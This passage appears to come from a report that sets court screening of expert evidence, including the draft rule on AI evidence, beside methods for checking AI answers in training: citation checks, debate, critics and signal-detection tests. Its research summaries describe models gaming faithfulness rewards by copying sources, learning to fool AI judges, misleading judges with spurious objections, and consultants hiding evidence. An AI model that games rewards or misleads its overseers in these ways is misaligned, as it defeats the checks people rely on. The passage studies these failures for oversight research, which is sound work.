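| (a) | The expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact | The toxicologist only offers the view that chemical companies care too little about safety |
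| (b) | The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | The toxicologist never found out how much PCB the worker was exposed to |
| (c) | The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods | The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many rats would have developed cancer anyway |
| (d) | The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case | The study was sound, but the rats received vastly larger doses than the worker, and the toxicologist does not account for the difference |

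The clauses overlap, so a trial judge could reasonably place some of these defects under a different clause. The 2023 amendment also changed clause (d) to refer to the expert's opinion as well as how the expert applied the method. This makes it easier to stop an expert from claiming more than a sound method can show. A toxicologist with good evidence that PCBs raise the risk of colon cancer might still have no basis for saying with certainty that they caused this man's illness.

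Under Rule 702, a court needs information about how the expert reached a conclusion, but it does not decide whether the conclusion is true. A sentence from the rat study saying that PCBs cause cancer might convince a lay reader without showing that the study lacked a control group or how large the doses were.

### Can trial judges recognize bad science?

Gatekeeping helps only if trial judges exclude unsound evidence more often than sound evidence. In 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 state trial judges about the *Daubert* criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers. But when asked to explain how they would apply the criteria, only about 5% showed that they clearly understood falsifiability, and about 4% that they clearly understood error rates. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, where they could rely on other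 people's assessment of the science.

Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested how judges decide whether to admit expert evidence in an experiment published in 2000. They gave 144 Florida judges a summary of a sexual harassment case that included an expert's research. The research was sound in some versions and had one of three flaws in others, the same flaws that McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez later tested on mock jurors. Neither the flaws nor peer review reliably affected the judges' decisions on whether to admit the research.

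A gatekeeper needs sensitivity, not just skepticism, in the sense those terms were used for jurors. Suppose parties offer 100 sound opinions and 100 unsound ones. A judge who admits 40 of each excludes 60 unsound opinions, but half of the opinions the jury hears are still unsound, as they would be without screening. If the judge instead admits 80 sound opinions and 20 unsound ones, the unsound share falls to 20%. The Florida experiment suggests that some real gatekeeping is closer to the first case.

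However, the experiment probably underestimates what trial judges can do in court. Its participants had to find the flaws in a written summary by themselves. In a real case, the opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to explain the flaws in a brief, and the judge can hold a hearing and question the expert. Both studies are also about 25 years old, and many judges have since gained more experience with scientific evidence.

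Studies of actual cases also raise doubts about how much the wording of the rule matters. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon (2005) looked at how often defendants moved injury cases from state to federal court. If *Daubert* were stricter than *Frye*, defendants should have moved cases more often from states that still used *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon found no such effect. Trial judges may have become more careful with experts whichever test they applied.

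Courts have not been equally careful in every kind of case. In a review published in 2000, Michael Risinger found that civil defendants often succeeded in excluding the other side's experts, whereas criminal defendants rarely succeeded in excluding the prosecution's. This is worrying because much of the expert evidence in criminal trials came from forensic methods that had never been thoroughly tested.

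### PCAST's demand for measured error rates

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) examined methods that compare marks or samples, such as fingerprints, bite marks and bullets. It asked whether anyone had shown that the method works, and whether the examiner had applied it properly in the case at hand. These questions correspond to clauses (c) and (d) of Rule 702.

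PCAST said the way to show that such a method works is to measure its errors. Researchers give examiners samples whose origin the researchers know, then count the wrong answers. PCAST did not accept an examiner's experience, professional certification or confidence as a substitute. This rules out the credential that seemed to influence mock jurors in Schweitzer's fingerprint and bite-mark experiments.

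Analysis of DNA from a single person passed, and so did fingerprint comparison, although PCAST found more fingerprint errors than most people would expect. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the rate of false fingerprint matches could have been as high as one in 306 in one study and one in 18 in another, though some errors in the second may have been clerical. Bite-mark comparison failed badly, and PCAST thought it was unlikely to improve. PCAST found only one suitably designed study of firearms analysis, which it did not consider enough.

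This standard is demanding, but an outsider can use it fairly easily. A trial judge can understand how often examiners wrongly declared a match in tests without knowing how they compare the ridges on a fingertip. The test samples must resemble those in real cases, though, and examiners may be more careful when they know they are being tested. PCAST could only advise, and the Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations on what evidence to offer in court. Courts went on admitting methods that PCAST had criticized.

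*Expert calls for stronger standards for courts weighing scientific evidence, expertise* (Tyrrell, 2023) reports a later proposal by the evidence scholar Jennifer Mnookin for a national commission of judges, scientists, legal academics and forensic practitioners. The commission would develop a framework to ensure that courts admit only valid forensic science, so individual trial judges would not have to assess the same method from scratch in every case.

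### When admission lends credibility

Screening can do harm if jurors take it as an endorsement. A trial judge who admits an opinion has decided only that it meets the conditions of Rule 702. Jurors may assume that the judge found the opinion convincing, or may at least overestimate how thoroughly the judge checked it.

In 2009, Schweitzer and Saks found that people were more persuaded by the same expert evidence when it was presented as courtroom testimony, which they tended to assume a judge had reviewed. They called this the "gatekeeper effect". The extra trust is reasonable if judges are good at excluding unsound evidence. Otherwise, jurors may scrutinize a weak study less than they would have outside court, because they think someone else has already checked it.

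### Giving the gatekeeper expert help

Rule 706 lets trial judges appoint an expert who works for neither side. Probably the best-known use came in the 1990s, when thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had made them ill. The federal judge handling the claims appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support a link with the diseases they examined. But such appointments are rare. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of the federal trial judges who responded had ever made one. Many thought that appointing experts interfered with a system in which the parties present the evidence. Jurors may also defer to a court-appointed expert, which gives that person's errors a lot of influence.

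In *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (2025), Faigman proposes that courts borrow peer review from science by having independent specialists assess the experts' reports and give the court their views. Faigman accepts that trial judges are often the right people to make these decisions, but considers them badly unprepared. The cost would be hardest to meet in criminal cases, which have less money. In *Putting Scientific Peer Review in the Courtroom*, Faigman suggests covering it by redirecting some of what courts and prosecutors already spend on expert testimony.

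*Rules Suggestion 24-EV-I*, a 2024 submission to the federal rulemakers, argues that peer review is a poor sign of reliability, since scientists take many unreviewed papers seriously and only one of Einstein's papers was peer-reviewed. This is a fair objection to treating journal publication as proof of quality, but it has less force against Faigman's plan, in which reviewers would look at the report the expert wrote for the case. Journal reviewers judge whether a study deserves publication, not whether it explains one worker's cancer. A court's reviewers could address that second question, though the court would still have to choose them well and decide what to do if they disagreed.

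Sevier, in *Redesigning the Science Court*, discusses a more radical option, which is to move complex scientific cases from generalist judges to a specialized court. Its judges would understand the methods better, but specialists can share the assumptions of their field. Asking bite-mark examiners whether bite-mark comparison works has the same problem.

Most trial judges rely on the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose fourth edition came out at the end of 2025. Goldberg and Appel (2026) say it explains in lay terms subjects that judges see regularly, such as statistics, DNA evidence and toxicology. It is not supposed to tell judges what to admit, but it is hard to explain a subject without influencing that decision when the parties dispute the subject itself. The new edition included a controversial chapter on climate science, which the judiciary then removed. According to Law360's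 *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate Chapter*, the National Academy of Sciences will review how the chapter was developed.

### Canada, England and Australia

Other common-law countries also screen experts, but with a different emphasis. In *R. v. Mohan* (1994), Canada's Supreme Court required expert evidence to be relevant and necessary, to come from a properly qualified expert, and not to breach any other rule of evidence. Necessity is a stricter test than the helpfulness Rule 702 requires, because it excludes expert testimony on matters that jurors can handle alone. Canadian courts also weigh the testimony's benefits against its risks, including the risk that jurors will rely on it too heavily.

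In *White Burgess* (2015), the same court added that an expert who is unable or unwilling to be fair, objective and non-partisan should not testify. It made this requirement easy to meet, and let an accountant testify even though another office of her firm had criticized the defendants' work, which gave the firm an interest in the dispute. American courts mostly leave an expert's bias to cross-examination.

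In 2011, the Law Commission recommended a statutory reliability test for expert evidence in criminal cases in England and Wales, but the government declined to legislate. Practice directions for the criminal courts have since listed factors a judge should consider, such as the quality of the data, the validity of the methods and whether the expert has properly explained the margin of uncertainty. These factors are similar to those in *Daubert* and Rule 702, but the practice directions have less authority than a statute.

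Australian courts have done the most to change how experts testify. In concurrent evidence, informally called "hot-tubbing", the experts first meet without the lawyers and write down what they agree and disagree about. They then testify together in a discussion led by the judge, and can question each other directly. An expert who would give a lawyer a confident answer has to defend it to someone who knows the subject. The method is most common in civil cases without a jury. It needs at least two competent experts who disagree, so it can't reveal an error they share.

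### Proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

When an expert uses an AI system to reach an opinion, Rule 702 applies to that opinion, including the part the system played. But the rule may not apply if nobody testifies as an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition system and has no idea how it works. A jury could then hear what is in effect an expert opinion that nobody has shown to be reliable.

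The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The first draft applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same evidence would be expert testimony if it came from a person. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, and published the draft that August. By February 2026 it had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

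Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it covers a great deal of ordinary software, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department considered the rule unnecessary because it believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

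The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. One fear was that parties would read the rule as permission to replace human experts with software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. If she is right, the rule would add a condition to something parties can already do.

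Another objection was to borrowing Rule 702's wording. A statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of asking readers to translate terms written for human experts. But the same AI output might then have to meet one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to publish it again. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side. It would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although other proof could be enough in exceptional circumstances.

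Under the draft's explanatory note, which gives more practical detail than the rule, trial judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them. The party offering the results may overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This resembles PCAST's approach to human examiners, in which measured accuracy makes up for a process that nobody can fully inspect.

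The note's advice is more tentative on what should happen once evidence is admitted. Because nobody can cross-examine an AI system, the note suggests that trial judges consider telling jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Mock-jury research on eyewitness instructions gives little reason to expect such a warning would help jurors tell good output from bad.

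The committee overseeing the federal rules took no action on Rule 707 in June, and the advisory committee arranged for technical experts and lawyers to discuss it in the autumn. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate problem of whether a recording is genuine. An OpenAI lawyer told the panel that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI-generated images in future. Yet only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Brinsa points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody had challenged.

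The committee has also drafted a rule for claims that an item of evidence is a deepfake. The party making the claim would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the trial judge that it is more likely than not authentic. At present, a witness who recognizes the scene in a video can usually get it admitted. If there were a serious challenge, the draft would ordinarily require more than that witness's testimony, because a sincere witness may mistake a good fake for a real video.

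Rule 707 remains a draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Ontario may move faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported in early November that a committee there expected to have the text of its rules that month.

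Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different way to close the gap, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Some AI statements would still be admissible, as some human hearsay is. According to Furman's report, the present hearsay rule is a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system. Bellin's proposal would therefore have to rely on hearsay law's other ways of separating reliable statements from unreliable ones.

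## Checking and contesting evidence before it earns a reward

Developers can adapt a court's two defences against unreliable evidence to training. They can check citations automatically before a rater sees them, as a trial judge screens an expert witness, or have a second model argue against the answer, as the opposing side does at trial.

### Screening a citation

Suppose an agent answers a question and supports the answer with a quotation from a named source. Software could check the citation in four steps:

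1. **The source exists.** The software looks up the paper, court case or web page in an index. *ATTRICITE* (2026) builds this step into a small model that finds papers to cite. The model can name only papers that it has already retrieved from the database Semantic Scholar, so it can't invent one.
2. **The quotation is accurate.** The software searches the source for the exact words. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave their models a tool that marks matching quotations as verified, and told judges to trust no others.
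3. **The source supports the claim.** An entailment model or an AI judge compares the claim with the passage.
4. **The source is suitable.** The software compares the source with a list of approved publishers or, if researchers prepared the question in advance, with a list of the right documents. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes a reward of the second kind, which favours citations to documents known to support the answer.

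If a citation fails a check, the developer can withhold the reward or deduct points. Merely deleting the citation before raters see the answer would be a weaker remedy, because the agent would lose little by trying again.

The third step is hard to specify. In DEEPRUBRIC, Zhu and colleagues instruct an AI judge to rate a claim as fully supported if the passage supports most of the information in it, and partially supported if a small portion is missing or contradicted. A claim with one wrong detail could fit either description. The instructions for full support also include "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical", so the safest way to get full marks is to copy the source.

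The table matches each step with the nearest clause of Rule 702.

| Check | Nearest clause of Rule 702 | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | (b) sufficient facts or data | A real but worthless paper |
| The quotation is accurate | (b) sufficient facts or data | A quotation that stops just before the page calls the claim a myth |
| The source supports the claim | (d) reliable application to the case | A claim that follows from a false passage |
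| The source is suitable | (c) reliable principles and methods | An error in a respectable source |

Clause (a), which requires testimony to help the jury, has no counterpart here and is closer to the question of whether an answer is plausible.

The match is loosest for clause (c). A trial judge can ask how a toxicologist's study worked and whether it had a control group, but software that checks a list of approved publishers doesn't examine the study itself. The list is more like the older *Frye* test, which relied on what specialists generally accept. It would stop GopherCite from citing an advertisement to show that Red Bull gives you wings, an answer that passes the first three checks. But no automatic check establishes that a source is right, since a false sentence in a good encyclopedia passes all four and a true finding on an obscure website may fail the last.

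At trial, the party offering an expert has to show the judge that the testimony is reliable, and the other side has every reason to point out defects. Software that checks an agent's evidence has no such opponent. The agent also goes through the same checks thousands of times during training, so it can learn what they miss.

### Do the answers become more accurate?

Rewards for good citations usually improve the citations, but their effect on accuracy is smaller and less consistent. Huang and colleagues trained the model Llama-2-7B with one reward for including known right answers and two for citation quality. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes VERITAS, a method that rewards a search agent for right answers and for reasoning that properly uses the pages it has just retrieved. VERITAS doesn't reward citations as such, but it addresses the same problem of agents ignoring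 evidence they have found.

In the table, Huang and colleagues' starting point is their model after imitation training, and Xu and colleagues' is an agent rewarded only for right answers.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy | Use of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, ambiguous factual questions | 35.6% → 40.1% of known answers included | 74.8% → 77.8% of sentences supported |
| Huang and colleagues, questions needing explanations | 12.0% → 11.5% of known points included | 49.7% → 60.9% of sentences supported |
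| Huang and colleagues, specialist questions | 83.5% → 83.8% of claims factual | 51.3% → 66.1% of sentences supported |
| Xu and colleagues, seven sets of questions | 43.1% → 44.7% of answers right | 60.8% → 69.7% of reasoning faithful to the pages |

The gap is clearest on the specialist questions, which did not appear in training. The share of sentences with real support rose by about 15 points, but the share of factual claims hardly changed. Better citations may still have made those answers easier to check.

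Huang and colleagues also trained models on each kind of reward alone, and neither reward was a good substitute for the other. On questions that ask for a list, the model rewarded only for citation quality included 12.6% of the known answers, compared with 23.1% for the model rewarded only for right answers. On the ambiguous questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, but 79.4% of the citation-rewarded model's sentences had support, compared with only 49.5% of the other model's.

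Xu and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because their comparison agent already earned rewards for right answers. The gain of 1.6 points is small, but three repeat runs gave nearly the same result. The gain depended on limiting the reward for faithful reasoning. This reward counted for a twentieth as much as a right answer, and the researchers introduced it only after a full pass through the training data. When they applied it from the start, faithfulness rose further, to 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They describe this as a form of reward hacking.

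Sim and colleagues reward a citation only if the statement it supports contains a known correct answer. For models that reason before they answer, training with this reward raised average scores for correctness by 8.0%, for citations by 11.3% and for declining unanswerable questions by 15.2%. Models without such reasoning improved mainly in their citations, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, became much less accurate. Its correctness score fell from 62.5 to 51.3 on the ambiguous questions that Huang and colleagues also used.

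Agents can also game the checks. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models exploit faithfulness rewards by copying sentences from their sources, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. A copied sentence passes any test of whether the source supports it, even if it doesn't answer the question. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model for medical reasoning, limits how much the model can retrieve so that it can't attach many sources to each claim until one happens to support it.

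Honest examples can make a penalty more effective. In the Old Bailey experiments, Wei and colleagues had some prosecutors imitate GPT-5.4-mini arguments that contained no forbidden tactics before training them with a penalty. The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor then reduced its use of those tactics by 72%, compared with 57% under the same penalty without the examples, and became slightly more persuasive.

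### Debate and consultancy

Automatic checks of this kind can reject a bad citation but don't show a rater what the agent left out, which a second model could point out. In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each model earns its reward by winning. If one quotes only half of a paragraph, the other can show the judge the rest.

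Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Half the time, the model has to argue for the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where the judge depends on one expert who may be wrong and nobody contradicts that expert.

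An early experiment found no benefit from showing people opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers argued for right or wrong answers to questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. Then 194 other people chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the passage. They were more accurate when they also saw short extracts chosen by the writers, but adding the arguments did not help further. In a later survey, a quarter of respondents distrusted the arguments. Each writer argued without seeing the other side's case, so the arguments contained no rebuttals.

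Later experiments let the two sides answer each other. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, many of them from a university debate team, who had read a story that the judge had not. The debaters could reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Khan and colleagues gave the same task to AI debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debaters on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views of the disease. The newest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used debates about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. All four studies used human judges and offered two possible answers.

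| Experiment | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (consultancy group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (consultancy group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy by nine or ten points every time, but accuracy varied widely. In the two story experiments, the debaters, but not the judge, had a text that settled the question, so even a partisan debater gave the judge useful evidence. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such text. Accuracy in their debate group also began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise may only reflect people with false beliefs becoming unsure.

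Rahman and colleagues' results show how strongly a lone consultant can influence people. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept the right answer. When judges started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they were right.

Consultancy is also a low standard to compare debate against, because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task, including mathematics, coding and logic. But Carro and colleagues point out that when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

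Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. With human judges, the best method was to combine several verdicts after the debate, giving more weight to confident judges, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not add to accuracy.

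### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection to make their models more persuasive. The models wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which had neither the story nor the right answers, picked the version most likely to persuade the judge.

Selecting for persuasiveness made AI judges more accurate in debate, because it helped the side with the right answer more. It made them less accurate in consultancy, where a consultant argues unopposed, because it helped consultants with wrong answers more. Rewarding persuasion can therefore increase or reduce accuracy, depending on whether there is an equally persuasive opponent. The experiment did not change the models themselves, and both debaters could quote from a text that contained the answer.

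Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared people with GPT-4. The people were more skilled, and judges were more accurate after human debates than after GPT-4 debates, but less accurate after human consultancies than after GPT-4 consultancies. With GPT-4, debate and consultancy worked equally well. The judges' errors suggest why skill helps in debate but hurts in consultancy. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancies, the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence, which a better consultant could do more often.

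### Training against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic improves training itself. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions. A weaker AI model read each solution and criticism, without access to the right answer, and voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The rewards were

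solver's reward = *r*, critic's reward = 1 − *r*

where *r* is the share of votes in favour of the solution. In a comparison run without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Two points is a modest gain, and the stability probably matters more. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

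In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words, though this also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such limits will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also describe parallel work by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

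A critic can also help label answers without debate training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve coding and logic problems and weaker ones judge the solutions. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked solutions less often once it had a critic's opinion to rely on.

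Prover–verifier games also train the judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea to Anil and colleagues (2021). In a later version by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), a model called the prover writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, using the known answers, and the cycle repeats. The sneaky solutions give the verifier practice with errors it would otherwise miss.

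Elasky and colleagues note that these games are meant to produce reasoning a weak verifier can follow, not directly to produce true conclusions. The games also require known answers. For citations, a sneaky prover could look for genuine quotations that make false claims seem well supported. These would be useful training examples for a reward model that has seen only honest attempts.

### Does contest make truth pay?

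The argument for letting an opponent contest the evidence is that a false answer then has to survive someone looking for its weakest point. The judge only has to recognize the flaw once the opponent points it out. Debate can also save the judge time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, in a mathematical model of debate, a judge can decide even complex questions by inspecting very little of the transcript.

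But some flaws are too well hidden to point out. A debater might split a false argument into a hundred plausible steps, with neither side knowing which one is wrong. The honest debater can object to the conclusion but can't show the judge where the reasoning fails. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Elasky and colleagues mention prover–estimator debate, a theoretical design meant to reduce the problem.

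The opponent also needs access to the evidence. Michael and colleagues gave both debaters the full text of the story, as did Khan and colleagues. If an agent cites a private database and its opponent can see only the quotation, the opponent can't find what the agent left out. An opponent that learned the same misconception as the agent in training won't object either.

Another worry is that judges will come to doubt both sides, as mock jurors often did when they heard opposing experts. Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings are evidence against this. Their judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones and were not just more skeptical. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, however, the critic won almost every time and made the judge reject nearly everything.

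Debaters can also mislead people with true evidence, even when opponents can contest it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a judge can correctly verify a claim and still adopt the debater's interpretation of it. An opponent can offer another interpretation, but choosing between them is harder than checking a quotation.

Repeated checks help only if they can catch different errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person questioning a model over several rounds, and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Call these rates *s* and *e*. If rounds are independent, the chance that a false claim survives *k* of them is at most

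(s + e)^k

With *s* at 20% and *e* at 10%, a false claim has less than a 3% chance of surviving three rounds. But a quotation that misleads a rater because it leaves out the next sentence will probably mislead the same rater every time, in which case three rounds are no better than one.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models cooperate instead of compete. They reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, which raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. The method is similar to the Australian practice of having experts write down what they disagree about before they testify.

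### What each method costs

Automatic checks take no human time for each answer, but they do take computing power. Xu and colleagues found a large AI judge too slow and expensive to use during training. They had it label 27,000 examples and used most of these to train a smaller model to imitate it. On 100 examples that one researcher labelled by hand, the smaller model matched the labels 91% of the time. Kenton and colleagues' critic used about half of each training batch, so the solver learned more slowly.

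Human judgments of debates take much more time and money. Parrish and colleagues' judges took about a minute to read a pair of arguments and choose an answer. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right, and the writers cost extra. Rahman and colleagues' judges, who could question the models over three rounds, took about 11 minutes per claim. At that rate, judging the roughly 27,400 pairs of answers that people rated for GopherCite's reward model would take about 5,000 hours.

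Debate can be shorter than consultancy. Michael and colleagues' debates were 68% as long as their consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. Developers may also be able to drop most of the exchange. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the critic's first response, their AI judges did about as well as with the full debate.

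## Tests that tell persuasion from accuracy

GopherCite's headline scores were approval rates, the share of answers that raters accepted. An approval rate depends on how often the agent is right (*q*), how often raters accept its right answers (*H*), and how often they accept its wrong ones (*F*).

approval = q × H + (1 − q) × F

Training can raise approval through any of the three, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which. The rate also depends on what the judge can see. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), three groups of 54 people accepted between 64.7% and 86.5% of an AI system's answers, depending on the kind of supporting information they had.

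To measure the three separately, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the raters don't, and they must keep those questions out of all training. They save copies of the agent at several points in training, have each copy answer the same questions, and shuffle the answers so that raters can't tell which copy wrote them. After the raters accept or reject each answer, the researchers use the correct answers to calculate *q*, *H* and *F* for each copy. They need at least two copies, one from before training and one from after, but more are better because accuracy may rise early in training and the acceptance of wrong answers later.

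### Sensitivity and the tendency to accept

Signal detection theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it passes some threshold. A rater who accepts an answer once it seems convincing enough fits this description. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

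Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, or how many standard deviations more convincing the average right answer is than the average wrong one. The second, c, is zero if the rater makes both kinds of mistake equally often and negative if the rater leans towards accepting answers.

Take the agent from the earlier example that learned to persuade without becoming more accurate. Before training, raters accepted 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones:

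d′ = 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37 and c = −(0.84 − 0.52) / 2 = −0.16

After training they accepted 95% and 85%:

d′ = 1.64 − 1.04 = 0.61 and c = −(1.64 + 1.04) / 2 = −1.34

Sensitivity fell by more than half, and the tendency to accept answers, measured by c, rose sharply. In a blind test, the same people judge a shuffled mixture of answers from before and after training, so they can't have relaxed their standards for the new ones. The change in c would therefore mean that training had made both right and wrong answers more convincing.

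The next table shows how to read the results. The agent starts with 60% accuracy. Raters accept 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 60%. In every row except the first, approval rises to 70%.

| What training improved | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accuracy nor persuasion | 60% | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 80% |
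| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 91% |
| Persuasion | 60% | 80% | 55% | 0.72 | −0.48 | 69% |
| Both | 70% | 80% | 47% | 0.92 | −0.38 | 80% |
| Evidence for right answers only | 60% | 97% | 30% | 2.41 | −0.68 | 83% |

The last row describes legitimate persuasion. Because *c* also falls in this case, a fall in *c* alone doesn't show that training has made errors more convincing. Researchers also have to look at *F*.

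The final column is the share of accepted answers that are right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls the remaining share, the accepted answers that are wrong, false trust. In that study, false trust was lowest when people saw points both for and against an answer. False trust is probably the figure that matters most to users, but it also falls whenever the agent gets more questions right, so it can't replace *F* as a measure of how convincing the errors are.

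In a small sample, z(*F*) can be infinite, as it is when raters accept none of 20 wrong answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of wrong answers accepted and 1 to the total, so *F* becomes 0.5/21, or about 2.4%.

d′ also assumes that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they are. In the worked example, if right answers varied about twice as much as wrong ones, making every answer more convincing by the same amount would raise acceptance from 80% to 95% for right answers and from 30% to 85% for wrong ones. The drop in d′ would then exaggerate the loss of information in the answers, although accepted answers would still be less reliable than before.

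Researchers can guard against this by asking raters how confident they are instead of for a yes or no. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each level of confidence then acts as a separate threshold. Researchers can use the curve these thresholds produce to calculate the chance that a random right answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, without assuming anything about how the ratings are distributed.

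### Controls

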